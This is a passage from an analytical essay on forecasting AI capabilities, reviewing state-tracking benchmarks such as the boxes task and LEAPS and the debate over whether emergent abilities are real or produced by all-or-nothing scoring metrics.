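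The best Winograd scores were flat, at 58% in 2016 and 57.1% in 2018, though on slightly different questions. About a year later, models had nearly solved the test, which the earlier scores gave almost no reason to expect.

A forecaster would have done better using the bet. Its score rose from zero in June 2022 to two in January 2024, and a straight line through those points reaches three around November 2024 and five around May 2026. Alexander counted three in December 2024, and the fifth came in June 2025, almost a year ahead of the line. With so few points and changing judges, some of that accuracy must be luck. People who forecast by judgment did no better. Users of a prediction market gave a 62% chance that the outside judges would declare Alexander the winner by the end of 2023, which was too early, and Vitor had expected the limit to last beyond 2025.

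The date also depends on what counts as a pass. Alexander first judged that Imagen had met the bet's threshold of three prompts in September 2022. Outside judges found that no model had met it by January 2024, and the first result the named judge confirmed came in June 2025. The same five prompts therefore give dates almost three years apart, mainly because judges differed in how strictly they assessed the images of a llama and a farmer. If a pass means meeting every requirement on the hardest prompts available, no model has passed yet. Anyone who wants to use such a series as a warning has to set the prompts, the number of attempts and the judge beforehand.

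The right scoring rule depends on the ability being forecast. If an attacker can try a step ten times and notice when it works, the bet's generous rule fits better, and a model becomes dangerous while most of its attempts still fail. If pairing one password with the wrong account would expose the whole operation, the strict rule is more relevant, and the same model may be years away from being dangerous.

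## What tests of state tracking have shown across model generations

The test record for state tracking in language models is shorter than the one for binding. Much of it goes back to the boxes task, which Najoung Kim and Sebastian Schuster introduced in 2023. A text lists what seven boxes contain and then gives up to 12 instructions that put objects in, take them out or move them. The model has to state what each box holds at the end. Here is a shortened example with three boxes:

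> Box 1 contains the key, Box 2 contains the map and the cup, Box 3 contains the bell. Move the map from Box 2 to Box 1. Remove the cup from Box 2. Put the coin into Box 2.

At the end, Box 1 holds the key and the map, Box 2 holds the coin, and Box 3 still holds the bell.

### Boxes that stay the same

A model can ignore the instructions and still give the right contents for any box they don't touch, by copying from the first sentence. Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal (2024) therefore report separate scores for untouched boxes in *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models*. Llama 7B, an open model from 2023, got 28.7% of all boxes right, including 97.9% of the untouched boxes but only 4.3% of the others. These figures imply that about 26% of the boxes were untouched, so copying accounts for nearly all of the overall score.

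The overall score can rank models in the wrong order. A version of Llama 7B with extra arithmetic training scored lower than the original overall (27.6%) but slightly higher on boxes whose contents had changed (5.9%). On those boxes, neither version did better than random guessing among the objects mentioned with each box.

### Which models passed, and what code had to do with it

In the 2023 tests, GPT-3.5 could track the boxes to some extent, but GPT-3 could not. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (Drożdż and Heilbron, 2026) recounts that models trained only on text failed entirely, even with 175 billion parameters. Kim and Schuster suspected that the difference came from code in the training data, because a program only works if its author keeps track of what each variable holds. They couldn't check this because OpenAI had published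 little about how it trained the two models.

Kim and colleagues tested the idea in 2024 on pairs of open models, each made up of an original and a version of it trained on more code. Code Llama, for example, is Llama 2 trained on about 500 billion more tokens. At 13 and 70 billion parameters, the code-trained versions consistently beat their originals on boxes that had changed. At 7 billion parameters, Code Llama gained little, but DeepSeek-Coder, trained on 2 trillion additional tokens, clearly improved. Extra training on mathematics made little difference, though some of the mathematics datasets were far smaller than the code datasets. The best model, a 70-billion-parameter Code Llama also trained to follow instructions, got 64.9% of the changed boxes right.

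As with binding, a forecaster who watched only architecture and model size would have missed the effect of the training data.

### Accuracy by number of updates

*Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models* (Rezaee, Camacho-Collados and Pilehvar, November 2025) reports results for models from several earlier generations. In one task, one person holds an apple, another holds a banana and a third holds nothing, and they swap what they hold up to ten times. The model has to say what one of them ends up with, so a guess is right about a third of the time. The table gives the share of correct answers, with and without an instruction to reason in writing first.

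| Model | No swaps | 1 swap | 2 swaps | 5 swaps | 10 swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 100% | 62% | 45% | 31% | 38% |
| GPT-3.5, told to reason | 100% | 84% | 47% | 35% | 36% |
| Llama 3 70B | 100% | 100% | 58% | 32% | 24% |
| Llama 3 70B, told to reason | 100% | 100% | 72% | 82% | 62% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4o, told to reason | 100% | 100% | 98% | 100% | 100% |

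Every model scored perfectly when there were no swaps, so they all understood the question. GPT-3.5 lost track after one or two swaps, and telling it to reason barely helped, so writing out intermediate steps isn't enough if the model can't keep them correct. Llama 3 70B could use its written steps, but not reliably.

GPT-4o's perfect score after ten swaps seems to contradict the 33.0% that Cohen and Mooney measured for it on ten swaps of three cups. The likely explanation is that GPT-4o reasoned in writing even when it wasn't told to. Rezaee and colleagues found that its answers got longer as the number of swaps rose, with a correlation of 0.85 without an instruction to reason and 0.91 with one. Cohen and Mooney made it answer immediately, so the "no reasoning" rows of the two studies are not comparable.

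Accuracy also depends on the kind of update. In a second task, people stand in a line, and models did better when someone moved five units to the left than when two people swapped places. A model could add up one person's moves in any order, which doesn't work for swaps. In a third task, pressing a switch turns lights on or off, and only the last press that affects a room matters. Finding that press is closer to looking something up than to tracking state, which may be why Llama 3 70B, without being told to reason, was still right 88% of the time after five presses.

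Rezaee and colleagues also expected a line of five people to be harder than a line of three, but accuracy did not fall. With more people, questions were more often about two people whose relative order hadn't changed, so a model could answer from the starting positions. This is the same problem as with the untouched boxes.

### Do models track the boxes or look them up?

A model could solve the boxes task by updating a record after every instruction, or by waiting for the question and then gathering everything in the text about that box. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, looked for each method inside three open models, mainly the 13-billion-parameter Code Llama.

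Researchers trained probes on the model's activations at the last word before its answer. Probes for which box each object was in were right less than 30% of the time for objects that the text had mentioned, where chance is about 12%. Probes for whether an object was in the box the question asked about were right almost 90% of the time, where chance is 50%. The model evidently had the contents of that one box available but no usable list of all seven. Earlier states of the box did not show up in earlier layers, although they should have if the model applied the instructions one after another. It seems to combine them all at once when the question arrives.

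This differs from the small transformers of Li and colleagues, which merged permutations layer by layer. Tang and colleagues suggest that the wording is responsible, since each instruction in the boxes task names the object it affects and the model can retrieve the name directly. (A probe can also miss information that the model stores in a form the probe can't read.)

Their most useful result for testing concerns removal. When the text says to remove the cup from Box 2, the model marks the cup as removed everywhere, whichever box the instruction named. In the original task this shortcut always works, because there is never more than one object of each kind. Tang and colleagues predicted where it should fail, wrote 300 items for each case, and counted how often a model wrongly left the object out:

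| Case | Code Llama 13B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| The text removes a hat from a box that never held it | 84% | 49% |
| Two boxes hold a pill, and the text removes one of them | 56% | 27% |
| The text removes a peach, then puts it into another box | 62% | 1% |

Erasing the removal mark inside Code Llama brought back the missing object in 66% of the failures in the first case and 73% in the second, which is good evidence that the mark caused those failures. In the third case, it brought the object back in only 24% of the failures, probably because the model also has to get the order of the two instructions right.

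A model can therefore score high on the original boxes task using a method that fails when a file exists in two folders or someone restores a deleted account. The larger model does much better on the third case but still fails about half the time on the first.

### Small models and ordinary stories

The boxes task reads like a logic puzzle, and Drożdż and Heilbron suspected that this made models look worse at state tracking than they are. In August 2026 they published a test built from short stories. In a typical story, Lila picks up a bookmark, puts it in a bag, moves it to a drawer and glances out of the window. The harder stories have up to four objects and four locations.

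Because small models are bad at answering questions, the main test compared the probabilities a model gave to two continuations, one in which Lila later takes the bookmark from the drawer and one in which she takes it from the bag. The model passes if it gives the right one a higher probability, and guessing is right half the time. Accuracy in the Pythia family, a set of open models from 2023, rose from 53.5% at 70 million parameters to 89.6% at 12 billion. The researchers say the models reached human accuracy, which was 79.3% on a matching two-choice test, at 410 million parameters. Replacing the objects with invented words or absurd objects, such as a cathedral in a drawer, changed accuracy by at most three percentage points.

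So a model far smaller than GPT-3 could track objects as well as people do, on a test that appeared three years after the model. This changes when the ability seems to have arrived, but the boxes task demands a much stronger one. Most objects in the stories move once or not at all, and the people had 40 seconds to read each story and 15 seconds to answer. In some published examples, the wrong continuation also names a place the story never mentioned, so a model could pass by assigning higher probability to words already in the story. These models' training data included code, so the result doesn't show whether code is necessary.

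At the other end of the range, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B were close to perfect at every level, so the test can't distinguish them from newer models.

### Updates that change many things at once

Two benchmarks from 2026 show much larger and more recent models failing. *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) comes from research on using language models to imitate software so that other AI systems can practice on the imitation. The benchmark gives the model a program's complete current state, one command and the code that carries it out. The model has to predict every resulting change, and a single wrong value counts as a failure.

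All seven models tested, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, were almost perfect on commands that change nothing, but with reasoning turned on they got between 19.0% and 24.7% right on commands that change something. Reasoning raised DeepSeek-V3.2 from 10% to 19% on these commands and changed each of the other models' scores by less than three points. As with the boxes, the overall score obscures most of this gap, because a quarter of the items involve no change. A program that always predicted "nothing happens" would score 25% overall, compared with 39.0% to 43.5% for the models.

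Accuracy depends on how many changes the command causes. On a larger set with 100 items for each number of changes, Gemini 3.1 Pro got 81% right with one change, 39% with two and 5% with five. Liu and colleagues call this drop a cliff, though accuracy rose back to 24% with seven changes. They saw a similar recovery on the smaller set, which they attribute to many such commands applying one simple change repeatedly.

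On items with three or more changes, 23% to 28% of failures involved a value that no model could work out from the code, such as the exact time the command ran. Without reasoning, GPT-5.4 got 19% of these items right, and counting every such failure as a success would raise that to about 42%. Models more often failed by leaving things out. When a command should have added a new record, such as a log entry, failed answers omitted it in 68% to 79% of cases.

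This test also differs from the cup game in that it supplies the correct state before every command, so errors can't build up across steps. A model that misses side effects could do badly here and still follow a ball through a hundred swaps.

### Long lists of updates

In *LEAPS* (October 2026), Yen, Mani and colleagues instead used very long lists of simple updates. They gave 30 models inputs of 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, and the strongest ones up to 512,000. One of the six state-tracking tasks is the cup game with 100 tables, each with five cups and three balls, and a question about one table at the end. In other tasks, models track piles of coins, orders on a stock market, or files in a real software project.

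At 512,000 tokens, five leading models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, had almost no trouble finding a stated fact. On the cups, coins and market tasks, they were often no better than a naive strategy, such as guessing the positions at random. However, the models could not use code, and reasoning models were limited to about 16,000 tokens of reasoning. One Qwen model copied out the swaps in order and ran out of space at number 817, although only about one swap in a hundred concerned the table in question. Doubling the limit to 32,000 tokens didn't help the models Yen and colleagues tried it on.

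Each model's state-tracking result is a standardized score, where 0 is the average over all models and lengths up to 128,000 tokens, and 1 is one standard deviation above it. The ranking of models changes with length. At 8,000 tokens, the reasoning version of Qwen3.5-35B scored 0.97 and the base version, which had no post-training, scored 0.46. At 16,000 tokens, the reasoning version fell to −0.23, below the base version's 0.29, and it stayed behind at every greater length.

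### Why the scores disagree

Taken together, these studies make state tracking look solved since 2023, solved since 2024 or far from solved in late 2026. Most of the disagreement comes from the conditions of the test, since the same model can land on both sides:

| What differs | Model | Easier condition | Harder condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the model writes out its steps | GPT-4o, ten swaps | 100% | 33% |
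| Number of updates | Llama 3 70B, not told to reason | 100% after one swap | 24% after ten |
| Kind of update | Llama 3 70B, not told to reason | 88% after five switch presses | 32% after five swaps |
| Values changed by one command | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81% with one | 5% with five |

The third comparison is a little unfair, because guessing is right half the time with lights and a third of the time with swaps. Yen and colleagues made a cleaner comparison with their coins task, where each instruction either swaps two piles or adds or removes a coin. When they raised the share of swaps from 10% to 90%, scores on short inputs fell by as much as half.

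### Measuring where a model breaks

A test with one fixed difficulty gives useful information only about models near that difficulty. Ramezanali, Vazifeh and Santi (2025), in *seqBench*, varied the difficulty instead. Their models had to find a way through a maze described in words, picking up keys for locked doors, and the correct route could take anything from a few actions to several hundred. For each model, the success rate fell with the number of actions L roughly as

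P(L) = exp(−L/L₀),

where L₀ is the length at which the model still succeeds 37% of the time. It ranged from 1.6 actions for Llama 3.2 3B to 85.7 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. If every action carried the same risk, these figures would mean an error rate of about 46% per action for the first model and 1.2% for the second.

Suppose three successive models have breaking lengths of 5, 20 and 80 actions. The formula gives them scores of 14%, 61% and 88% on a 10-action test, and 0%, 1% and 29% on a 100-action test. With a pass mark of 50%, the short test shows a breakthrough at the second model and no change at the third, while all three models fail the long test. The breaking length quadruples each time, and it would still show progress after scores on the short test had reached their ceiling. METR's time horizon applies the same idea to tasks measured in human working time.

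The formula shouldn't be trusted far beyond the lengths tested, because the risk of a mistake per action isn't constant. Ramezanali and colleagues found that a mistake at the fifth action, for example, was more likely in an 80-action problem than in a 20-action one. The breaking length also depends on the version of the task. When the researchers added irrelevant facts to mazes of 40 to 60 actions, Gemini 2.5 Flash's score dropped from above 70% to about 20%. Finding a route takes planning as well as state tracking, so the cup game would give different breaking lengths.

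### Is there a trend?

None of these studies provides a series of scores that a forecaster could safely extrapolate. The boxes task has the longest history, from GPT-3 to Llama 3.1, but the procedure changed. In 2024, Kim and colleagues showed models two worked examples and forced their answers into the right format, whereas in 2026 Tang and colleagues used no worked examples. Rezaee and colleagues tested all their models on swapping tasks under identical conditions, but those models span little more than a year of releases, and the tasks stop at ten updates, where GPT-4o already scores 100%. *EnvSimBench* covers a single generation of models.

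*LEAPS* comes closest to a comparison across generations, because it tested models from 2024 to 2026 on the same tasks at the same lengths. GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher at 128,000 tokens (1.28) than Llama 3.1 70B, a 2024 model, did at 8,000 (0.51 for the instruction-tuned version). In a closer comparison, between two generations of one family, the plain version of Qwen3.5-35B did about as well at 64,000 tokens as the plain version of Qwen3-30B did at 16,000. This suggests that the length the models could manage grew roughly fourfold in about a year. The estimate is rough because both scores are averages over six different tasks and are only slightly above those of naive strategies. *LEAPS* also includes only one generation of proprietary models, which matter most for a warning.

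A better series would use a program to generate new items from a fixed recipe, so that no model could have memorized them. It would increase the length of the items until even the best model fails, and score only questions whose answer differs from the starting state. Each model would take the test three ways: answering immediately, writing with a stated limit, and using tools. Testers would have to enforce the instruction to answer immediately, given how GPT-4o behaved. Items that test newly discovered weaknesses, such as the global removal mark, should form a separate set, because adding them to the old set would make later scores impossible to compare with earlier ones.

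The small number of items also makes scores imprecise. Rezaee and colleagues used 50 items for each number of updates, and Yen and colleagues used 50 per task for the companies' models. With 50 items, a score of 50% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, which is larger than many differences between successive models.

Replacing one state-tracking task with another partway through a comparison of model generations wouldn't work. In *LEAPS*, results on the cup game correlated little with results on any other task, including the other state-tracking tasks. Old models also have to remain available so that testers can repeat the measurement when they find a flaw in it. This is easy with open models, but companies withdraw their older closed models.

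State-tracking results from just two models would be informative if one model came before a capability jump and the other after it. *LEAPS* tested GPT-5.6 Sol, which never completed AISI's hardest cyber range, but not GPT-6 Astra, which did. Its results therefore can't show whether state tracking improved much between the two.

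## Whether capability jumps are real or made by the metric

Many tasks count as done only if every step goes right. If a task has L steps and a model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others, the model completes the task with probability

P = p^L.

On a 50-step task, a model that completes each step with probability p = 0.90 succeeds in 0.5% of attempts, and a model with p = 0.99 succeeds in 60.5%. Scoring only finished tasks makes the ability seem to appear almost from nothing, when the success rate on single steps has risen by nine percentage points.

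The formula also gives the length of task that a model completes half the time, ln 0.5 / ln p, which is about 7 steps at p = 0.90, 69 at 0.99 and 693 at 0.999. Each tenfold cut in the error rate multiplies this length by about ten, even when the model's score on a one-step test can barely rise.

A capability jump could therefore come from the scoring method, without any sudden change in the model. Researchers have argued since 2022 about how many reported jumps arise this way. A narrow test of the underlying skill could help predict a jump if that skill improves steadily, but it may give no warning if something in the model changes abruptly.

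### When one weak ability holds back the rest

The steps of a real task require different abilities. Suppose a task needs three, which work with probabilities 0.95, 0.95 and 0.1. Multiplying these gives a 0.09 chance of success. If the weak ability improves to 0.9, the chance rises to 0.81, and a forecaster who had been tracking that ability would have seen the cause of the jump. Now suppose a task needs five abilities, each of which works with probability 0.6. The chance of success is 0.08, and raising one ability to 0.95 only brings it to 0.12. The narrow test would give a false alarm, showing a large improvement while the model still usually failed the task.

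Fixing one ability cannot raise the success rate above the product of the others. A narrow limit is the bottleneck only if that product is already high and the limited ability is poor. The logarithm of the success rate is a sum, ln P = ln p₁ + ln p₂ + …, whose terms show how much each ability contributes to failure. The weak ability accounts for 96% of the total in the first example, and each ability accounts for 20% in the second.

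How often the task uses the ability also matters. If a task requires 50 state updates, state tracking contributes a factor of p^50 to the product, where p is the accuracy per update. An accuracy of 95% looks good on a short test, but over 50 updates the factor is only about 0.08.

A forecaster therefore has to know how good the model is at everything else the task requires. One way to find out is to supply the missing ability from outside and see how far the success rate rises. Guo and colleagues came close to such a test when they gave models tools for permutation puzzles and got large gains, although the tools may also have helped the models find the moves.

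### Where the formula breaks down

Mistakes often cluster in certain tasks. Suppose a model handles half of all tasks perfectly and gets each step right with probability 0.8 on the rest. Its average step accuracy is 90%, but it completes about 50% of 50-step tasks, compared with 0.5% if every step on every task had a 90% chance of success. When difficulty varies this much, success appears earlier than the formula predicts and rises more gradually.

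Self-correction also raises success rates. A model that makes errors in 10% of its steps but corrects nine out of ten of them does as well as a model with p = 0.99. Better error-checking could therefore cause a jump in completed tasks without changing results on a test of single steps.

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) measured how far real models depart from the formula. They first used it to explain why METR's time horizon could double about every seven months while scores on short tests seemed to level off. A model that completes 8 steps half the time has to raise its step accuracy by 4.1 percentage points, from 91.7% to 95.8%, to complete 16 steps half the time. Going from 16 steps to 32 takes 2.1 points, and from 32 to 64 takes 1.1.

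In the experiment, the prompt contained a dictionary that paired five-letter words with numbers between −99 and 99. Each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The model had nothing to plan and needed no outside knowledge, so any failure had to come from carrying out the steps. The task is a simple form of state tracking in which the order of the updates doesn't matter.

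Except for two models with 4 billion parameters, every model got the first step right almost every time. But when the models had to answer without written reasoning, even the best, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% within 15 turns. A model with a constant step accuracy of 99% would have taken 69 turns to do so. Larger models lasted longer than smaller ones that did equally well on the first step, so a one-step test would have missed the difference.

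Step accuracy fell as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with a made-up history containing a chosen share of errors. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100, an effect the formula leaves out. Very large models were nearly perfect after an error-free history, but errors still lowered their accuracy. Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer didn't have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Training a model to reason can therefore remove a major cause of failure on long tasks while barely changing its first-step score.

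The researchers also measured how many numbers a model could add up in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, two of the largest open models of 2025, couldn't manage more than six. These are the results for four reasoning models from the same year, with the error rates they would imply if every step carried the same risk:

| Model | Numbers added | Implied error rate |
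|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 1 in 1,900 |
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,800 |

On a one-step test, all four would score between 99.8% and 100%. A model can also add up parts of the list separately and then combine them, so these aren't counts of steps that depend on one another. Sinha and colleagues add that doing better on their task is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks.

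### The case for emergence

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected the examples that started the dispute. It called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. In each example, models score close to chance up to a certain size and well above chance beyond it.

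| Ability | Model | Parameters when it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion |
| Adding and subtracting four- and five-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 175 billion |
| Giving truthful answers to misleading questions | Gopher | 280 billion |
| Telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM | 540 billion |

The last example shows the risk of reading too much into a narrow limit. The largest version of GPT-3 did no better than chance on this task. GPT-3's developers suggested that the architecture or the training objective might be the cause, and proposed a model that reads text in both directions. PaLM later succeeded with the same basic design as GPT-3 and far more training. A forecaster who accepted the architectural explanation would have wrongly expected success to require a new architecture.

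The model size at which an ability appears can vary. On 14 tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 language tests, GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters and LaMDA with 137 billion scored close to chance, while a version of PaLM with only 62 billion scored above chance. Wei and colleagues suggest that better training data, including more code, may explain this, but at the time nobody had trained the models needed to check.

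"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" (Wei et al., 2022) considers whether the metric is responsible for the jumps. A test that requires an exact match gives no credit for an answer that is almost right, so it can hide gradual progress. On six BIG-Bench tasks, the loss on the correct answers was already improving in small models whose scores hadn't moved. But the paper calls this explanation incomplete, because many of its examples are classification tasks, where the answer isn't a long string that has to be right throughout. The smooth loss curves also couldn't be used to predict the model size at which scores would begin to rise.

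### The case against it

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, turned the suspicion about metrics into predictions they could test. They start from the observation that loss usually falls smoothly as models grow. Suppose the loss per token for a model with N parameters is (N/c)^α, where c is a positive constant and α is negative. The probability of getting one token right is then

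p = exp(−(N/c)^α),

and the probability of getting all L tokens of an answer right is about p^L. For a long answer, this stays near zero over a wide range of sizes and then climbs steeply. An alternative is to count how many tokens someone would have to add, delete or replace to correct the answer. This number, the token edit distance, is about L(1 − p), and it falls gradually. Both scores describe the same outputs.

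Three-digit addition shows how much difference this can make. According to Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, a model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. If each answer has three digits and errors are independent, the cube roots of these scores give accuracies per digit of about 22%, 43% and 93%. That is a gain of about 19 percentage points per doubling in size between the first two models and 13 between the last two. The exact score seems to take off, but accuracy per digit doesn't speed up at all. There was also no model between 13 and 175 billion parameters, so a gradual rise in that range would have looked like a leap. (The models may not have produced one digit per token, so the calculation is only an illustration.)

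Schaeffer and colleagues tested their account on GPT-3 models of four sizes, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. With exact-match scoring, the ability to produce four- and five-digit answers seemed to emerge suddenly. When they scored the same outputs by edit distance, performance improved smoothly with model size. Exact-match accuracy also fell with answer length, roughly as p^L predicts.

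They then generated more test questions and found that even the smallest model scored above chance on exact match. A small test can easily miss such a low success rate. A model that succeeds on 0.5% of attempts has about a 60% chance of failing all 100 attempts in a test, and a tester would need almost 600 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. Some reported scores of zero were therefore based on too few questions to show that an ability was absent.

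The evidence for other model families came from published BIG-Bench results. These used 39 metrics, only four of which showed any emergence in a list of emergent abilities that Wei had compiled by hand. Two of the four, exact match and multiple-choice accuracy, accounted for more than 92% of the cases. This share is hard to interpret without knowing how often BIG-Bench used those two metrics. A more direct check used LaMDA, whose outputs were public. On tasks where its multiple-choice accuracy jumped, the jump disappeared under the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the right answer.

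Finally, they created jumps on purpose in vision models, where nobody had reported emergence. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted the share of photographs with an error below a fixed cutoff, the networks seemed to acquire the ability suddenly. They got similar results with handwritten characters by giving credit only when a network classified every character in a group correctly.

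These experiments show that a metric can produce a jump, but not that it produced every jump on Wei's list. The arithmetic results are the most convincing, because only the scoring changed. The argument is weaker for multiple-choice tests. Accuracy on a single question flips from 0 to 1 when the model gives the right option the highest probability. But a benchmark averages over many questions, so its score rises sharply only if many of them flip at about the same model size, which the metric alone doesn't explain.

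The paper says explicitly that large language models may still have emergent abilities. Schaeffer went somewhat further in an article by Stanford's institute for human-centered AI, which suggested that people could perhaps put the worry about unpredictable abilities "to bed". Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists didn't think the work fully dispelled the notion of emergence.

### Thresholds that survive a smooth metric

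In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) compared models by their loss during training instead of their size. They trained three models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and tested them on 12 benchmarks about every 43 billion tokens of training. Models of different sizes generally scored about the same when they had the same loss.

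On eight benchmarks, scores improved from the start as loss fell. On the other four, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to rise. These four were MMLU, the Chinese exam benchmark C-Eval, and two sets of math word problems, one in English and one in Chinese. The two exam benchmarks showed the same threshold when scored by the probability of the right option or by the Brier score.

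Their argument about the Brier score is a direct reply to the LaMDA result. For a question with four options, the score adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the truth, which is 1 for the right option and 0 for the others, so a lower score is better. If the right answers are evenly spread over A to D, a model that always chooses A with certainty averages 1.5, and a model that always gives each option 25% gets 0.75. Neither model has learned anything about the questions. A fall from 1.5 to 0.75 therefore shows only that the model has become less confident in its guesses, even though it looks like smooth progress.

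In Du and colleagues' own results, the Brier score improved before the threshold but was never better than 0.75. They also rechecked the four tasks on which LaMDA's jumps had disappeared. Assuming that the published scores were divided by the number of options, they calculated that only the largest LaMDA model beat guessing. If that is right, the ability was emergent under the smooth metric too.

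This is good evidence that some thresholds aren't created by the metric, although it covers only exam questions. The math problems had exact-match scoring, so p^L could still explain their flat start. Scores also climb gradually after the threshold as loss continues to fall, so the change is more of a bend than a jump. A forecaster who extended the flat part of the curve would still have been wrong, but would have had some time to notice.

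A threshold in loss also explains why an ability can appear at a particular model size. If the amount of training data is fixed, loss falls with size as E + (N₀/N)^α, where E is the loss that no increase in size can remove and N₀ and α are positive constants. It reaches a threshold η at

N = N₀(η − E)^(−1/α).

Someone who knew η could calculate this size in advance, but researchers learn η only when some model crosses it. The value 2.2 also doesn't carry over to other models, because loss depends on the training text and on how the model splits it into tokens.

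The four thresholds were close together, although the tests covered different subjects and two languages. This makes it harder to explain each jump by its own narrow limit, because models would probably have overcome separate limits at different times. Du and colleagues think the four benchmarks are harder than the rest. The multiple-choice format can't be the whole explanation, since performance on a reading test with a similar format improved from the start.

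Other researchers have reported breaks in continuous measures too. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, argues that some tasks, including modular arithmetic and French-to-English translation, still show discontinuities in the results that Schaeffer and colleagues said had become smooth. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) found simultaneous breaks in several measures, including word length and vocabulary. A metric with a cutoff can't have caused these breaks, but they occurred in small models, and a sudden change in word length is very different from a worrying new ability. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a survey from October 2026, still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested.

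Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, argues that debates over metrics and loss thresholds overlook what happens inside the network. Krakauer and colleagues would likewise reserve the word "emergence" for cases in which a model forms new, simpler internal representations, whether or not its score jumps. In Li and Webb's experiments on binding, some networks developed the general mechanism long after accuracy had leveled off. A smooth score therefore doesn't rule out a sudden change inside the model, and inspecting the model's internals might reveal one that the score doesn't reflect.

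### Why a smooth metric may not be enough

If the metric were the only problem, forecasters could choose a continuous one and extend the trend. Schaeffer and a larger group found that this often doesn't work for multiple-choice tests. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, followed five model families on twelve benchmarks through each stage of scoring:

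1. Start with the log-probability that the model gives to the right answer, out of everything it could write.
2. Convert this into an ordinary probability.
3. Divide it by the total probability of all the listed options.
4. Turn the result into accuracy, which is 1 if the right option has the highest probability and 0 otherwise, or into a Brier score.

For each question, they calculated how closely the score at each stage correlated with training compute. On a set of science questions, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of the log-probabilities, but for only 40% of the scores after the third stage. Converting to the Brier score made little further difference, and converting to accuracy weakened the correlation again.

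Accuracy on multiple-choice questions is hard to predict because it depends on the probabilities of the wrong options as well as the right one. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.4 on a question with four options. It answers correctly if the other three have 0.2 each, but not if one of them has 0.6. Knowing how the right answer's probability grows with training therefore isn't enough to predict whether the model will choose it. Probabilities on right and wrong options tend to rise together, but for a given probability on the right option, the probability on the wrong ones can vary by several orders of magnitude. These variations don't cancel out when researchers average over many questions.

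In 2023, Schaeffer and colleagues recommended continuous metrics as probably better for forecasting. The later result narrows that advice considerably. The log-probability of the right answer follows computation most closely, but it doesn't measure whether the model can distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Scores that do measure this, such as the Brier score, can be hard to predict even when they are continuous. Schaeffer and colleagues suggested that forecasters could also model the wrong options, one question at a time, but did not show that such forecasts would work.

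This affects minimal pairs in particular. A model passes by giving the right item a higher probability than an almost identical wrong one, so anything that raises the first probability will often raise the second too. If a picture shows a brown dog and a black cat, a model that learns more about dogs and cats may give a higher probability to both the correct caption and the one with the colors swapped, without getting better at telling them apart. A forecaster should therefore record the difference between the two log-probabilities. That difference can show progress before the model begins to pass, though it may not grow steadily.

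### What this means for a warning

Where p^L is a fair description, the metric argument strengthens the case for narrow tests. Suppose the error rate per step halves with each generation of models:

| Generation | Step accuracy | Success on a 50-step task | Success on a 500-step task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| 2 | 95.0% | 7.7% | 0.0% |
| 3 | 97.5% | 28% | 0.0% |
| 4 | 98.75% | 53% | 0.2% |
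| 5 | 99.38% | 73% | 4.4% |
| 6 | 99.69% | 86% | 21% |
| 7 | 99.84% | 92% | 46% |

The 500-step task shows no visible progress for three generations. A forecaster who measured single steps could have noticed the halving by the third generation and estimated when the long task would become feasible. On this view, a large jump in finished tasks can still be foreseeable.

In practice, the estimate would be much less certain than the table suggests. If a tester checks 1,000 steps and finds 10 errors, the true step accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 98.4% to 99.6%. On a 500-step task, that means a success rate anywhere from 0.03% to about 14%. The forecaster also has to know how many steps the dangerous task has, whether the test's steps resemble the task's, and how often the model repairs its own mistakes. Testing 20- or 50-step versions of the task helps, because the success rates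 show whether errors compound as expected.

The best argument for taking jumps seriously is that the all-or-nothing score may be the one that matters. If an attack causes harm only when it is complete, a model that gets 49 of 50 steps right does no harm, though a step-by-step score would give it 98%. The rise from 0.5% to 60.5% is then a real change in what an attacker can do, even if a smooth rise in p caused it. AISI's count of completed cyber ranges is an all-or-nothing score.

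That reply doesn't always justify using scores based on a single attempt. As in the bet on image models, repeated attempts can make up for a low success rate. If a model succeeds only 0.5% of the time, an attacker who can try 200 times without being caught has about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. Some attacks also do harm before reaching the final target, for example by exposing passwords, and scores that give partial credit measure those attacks more accurately.

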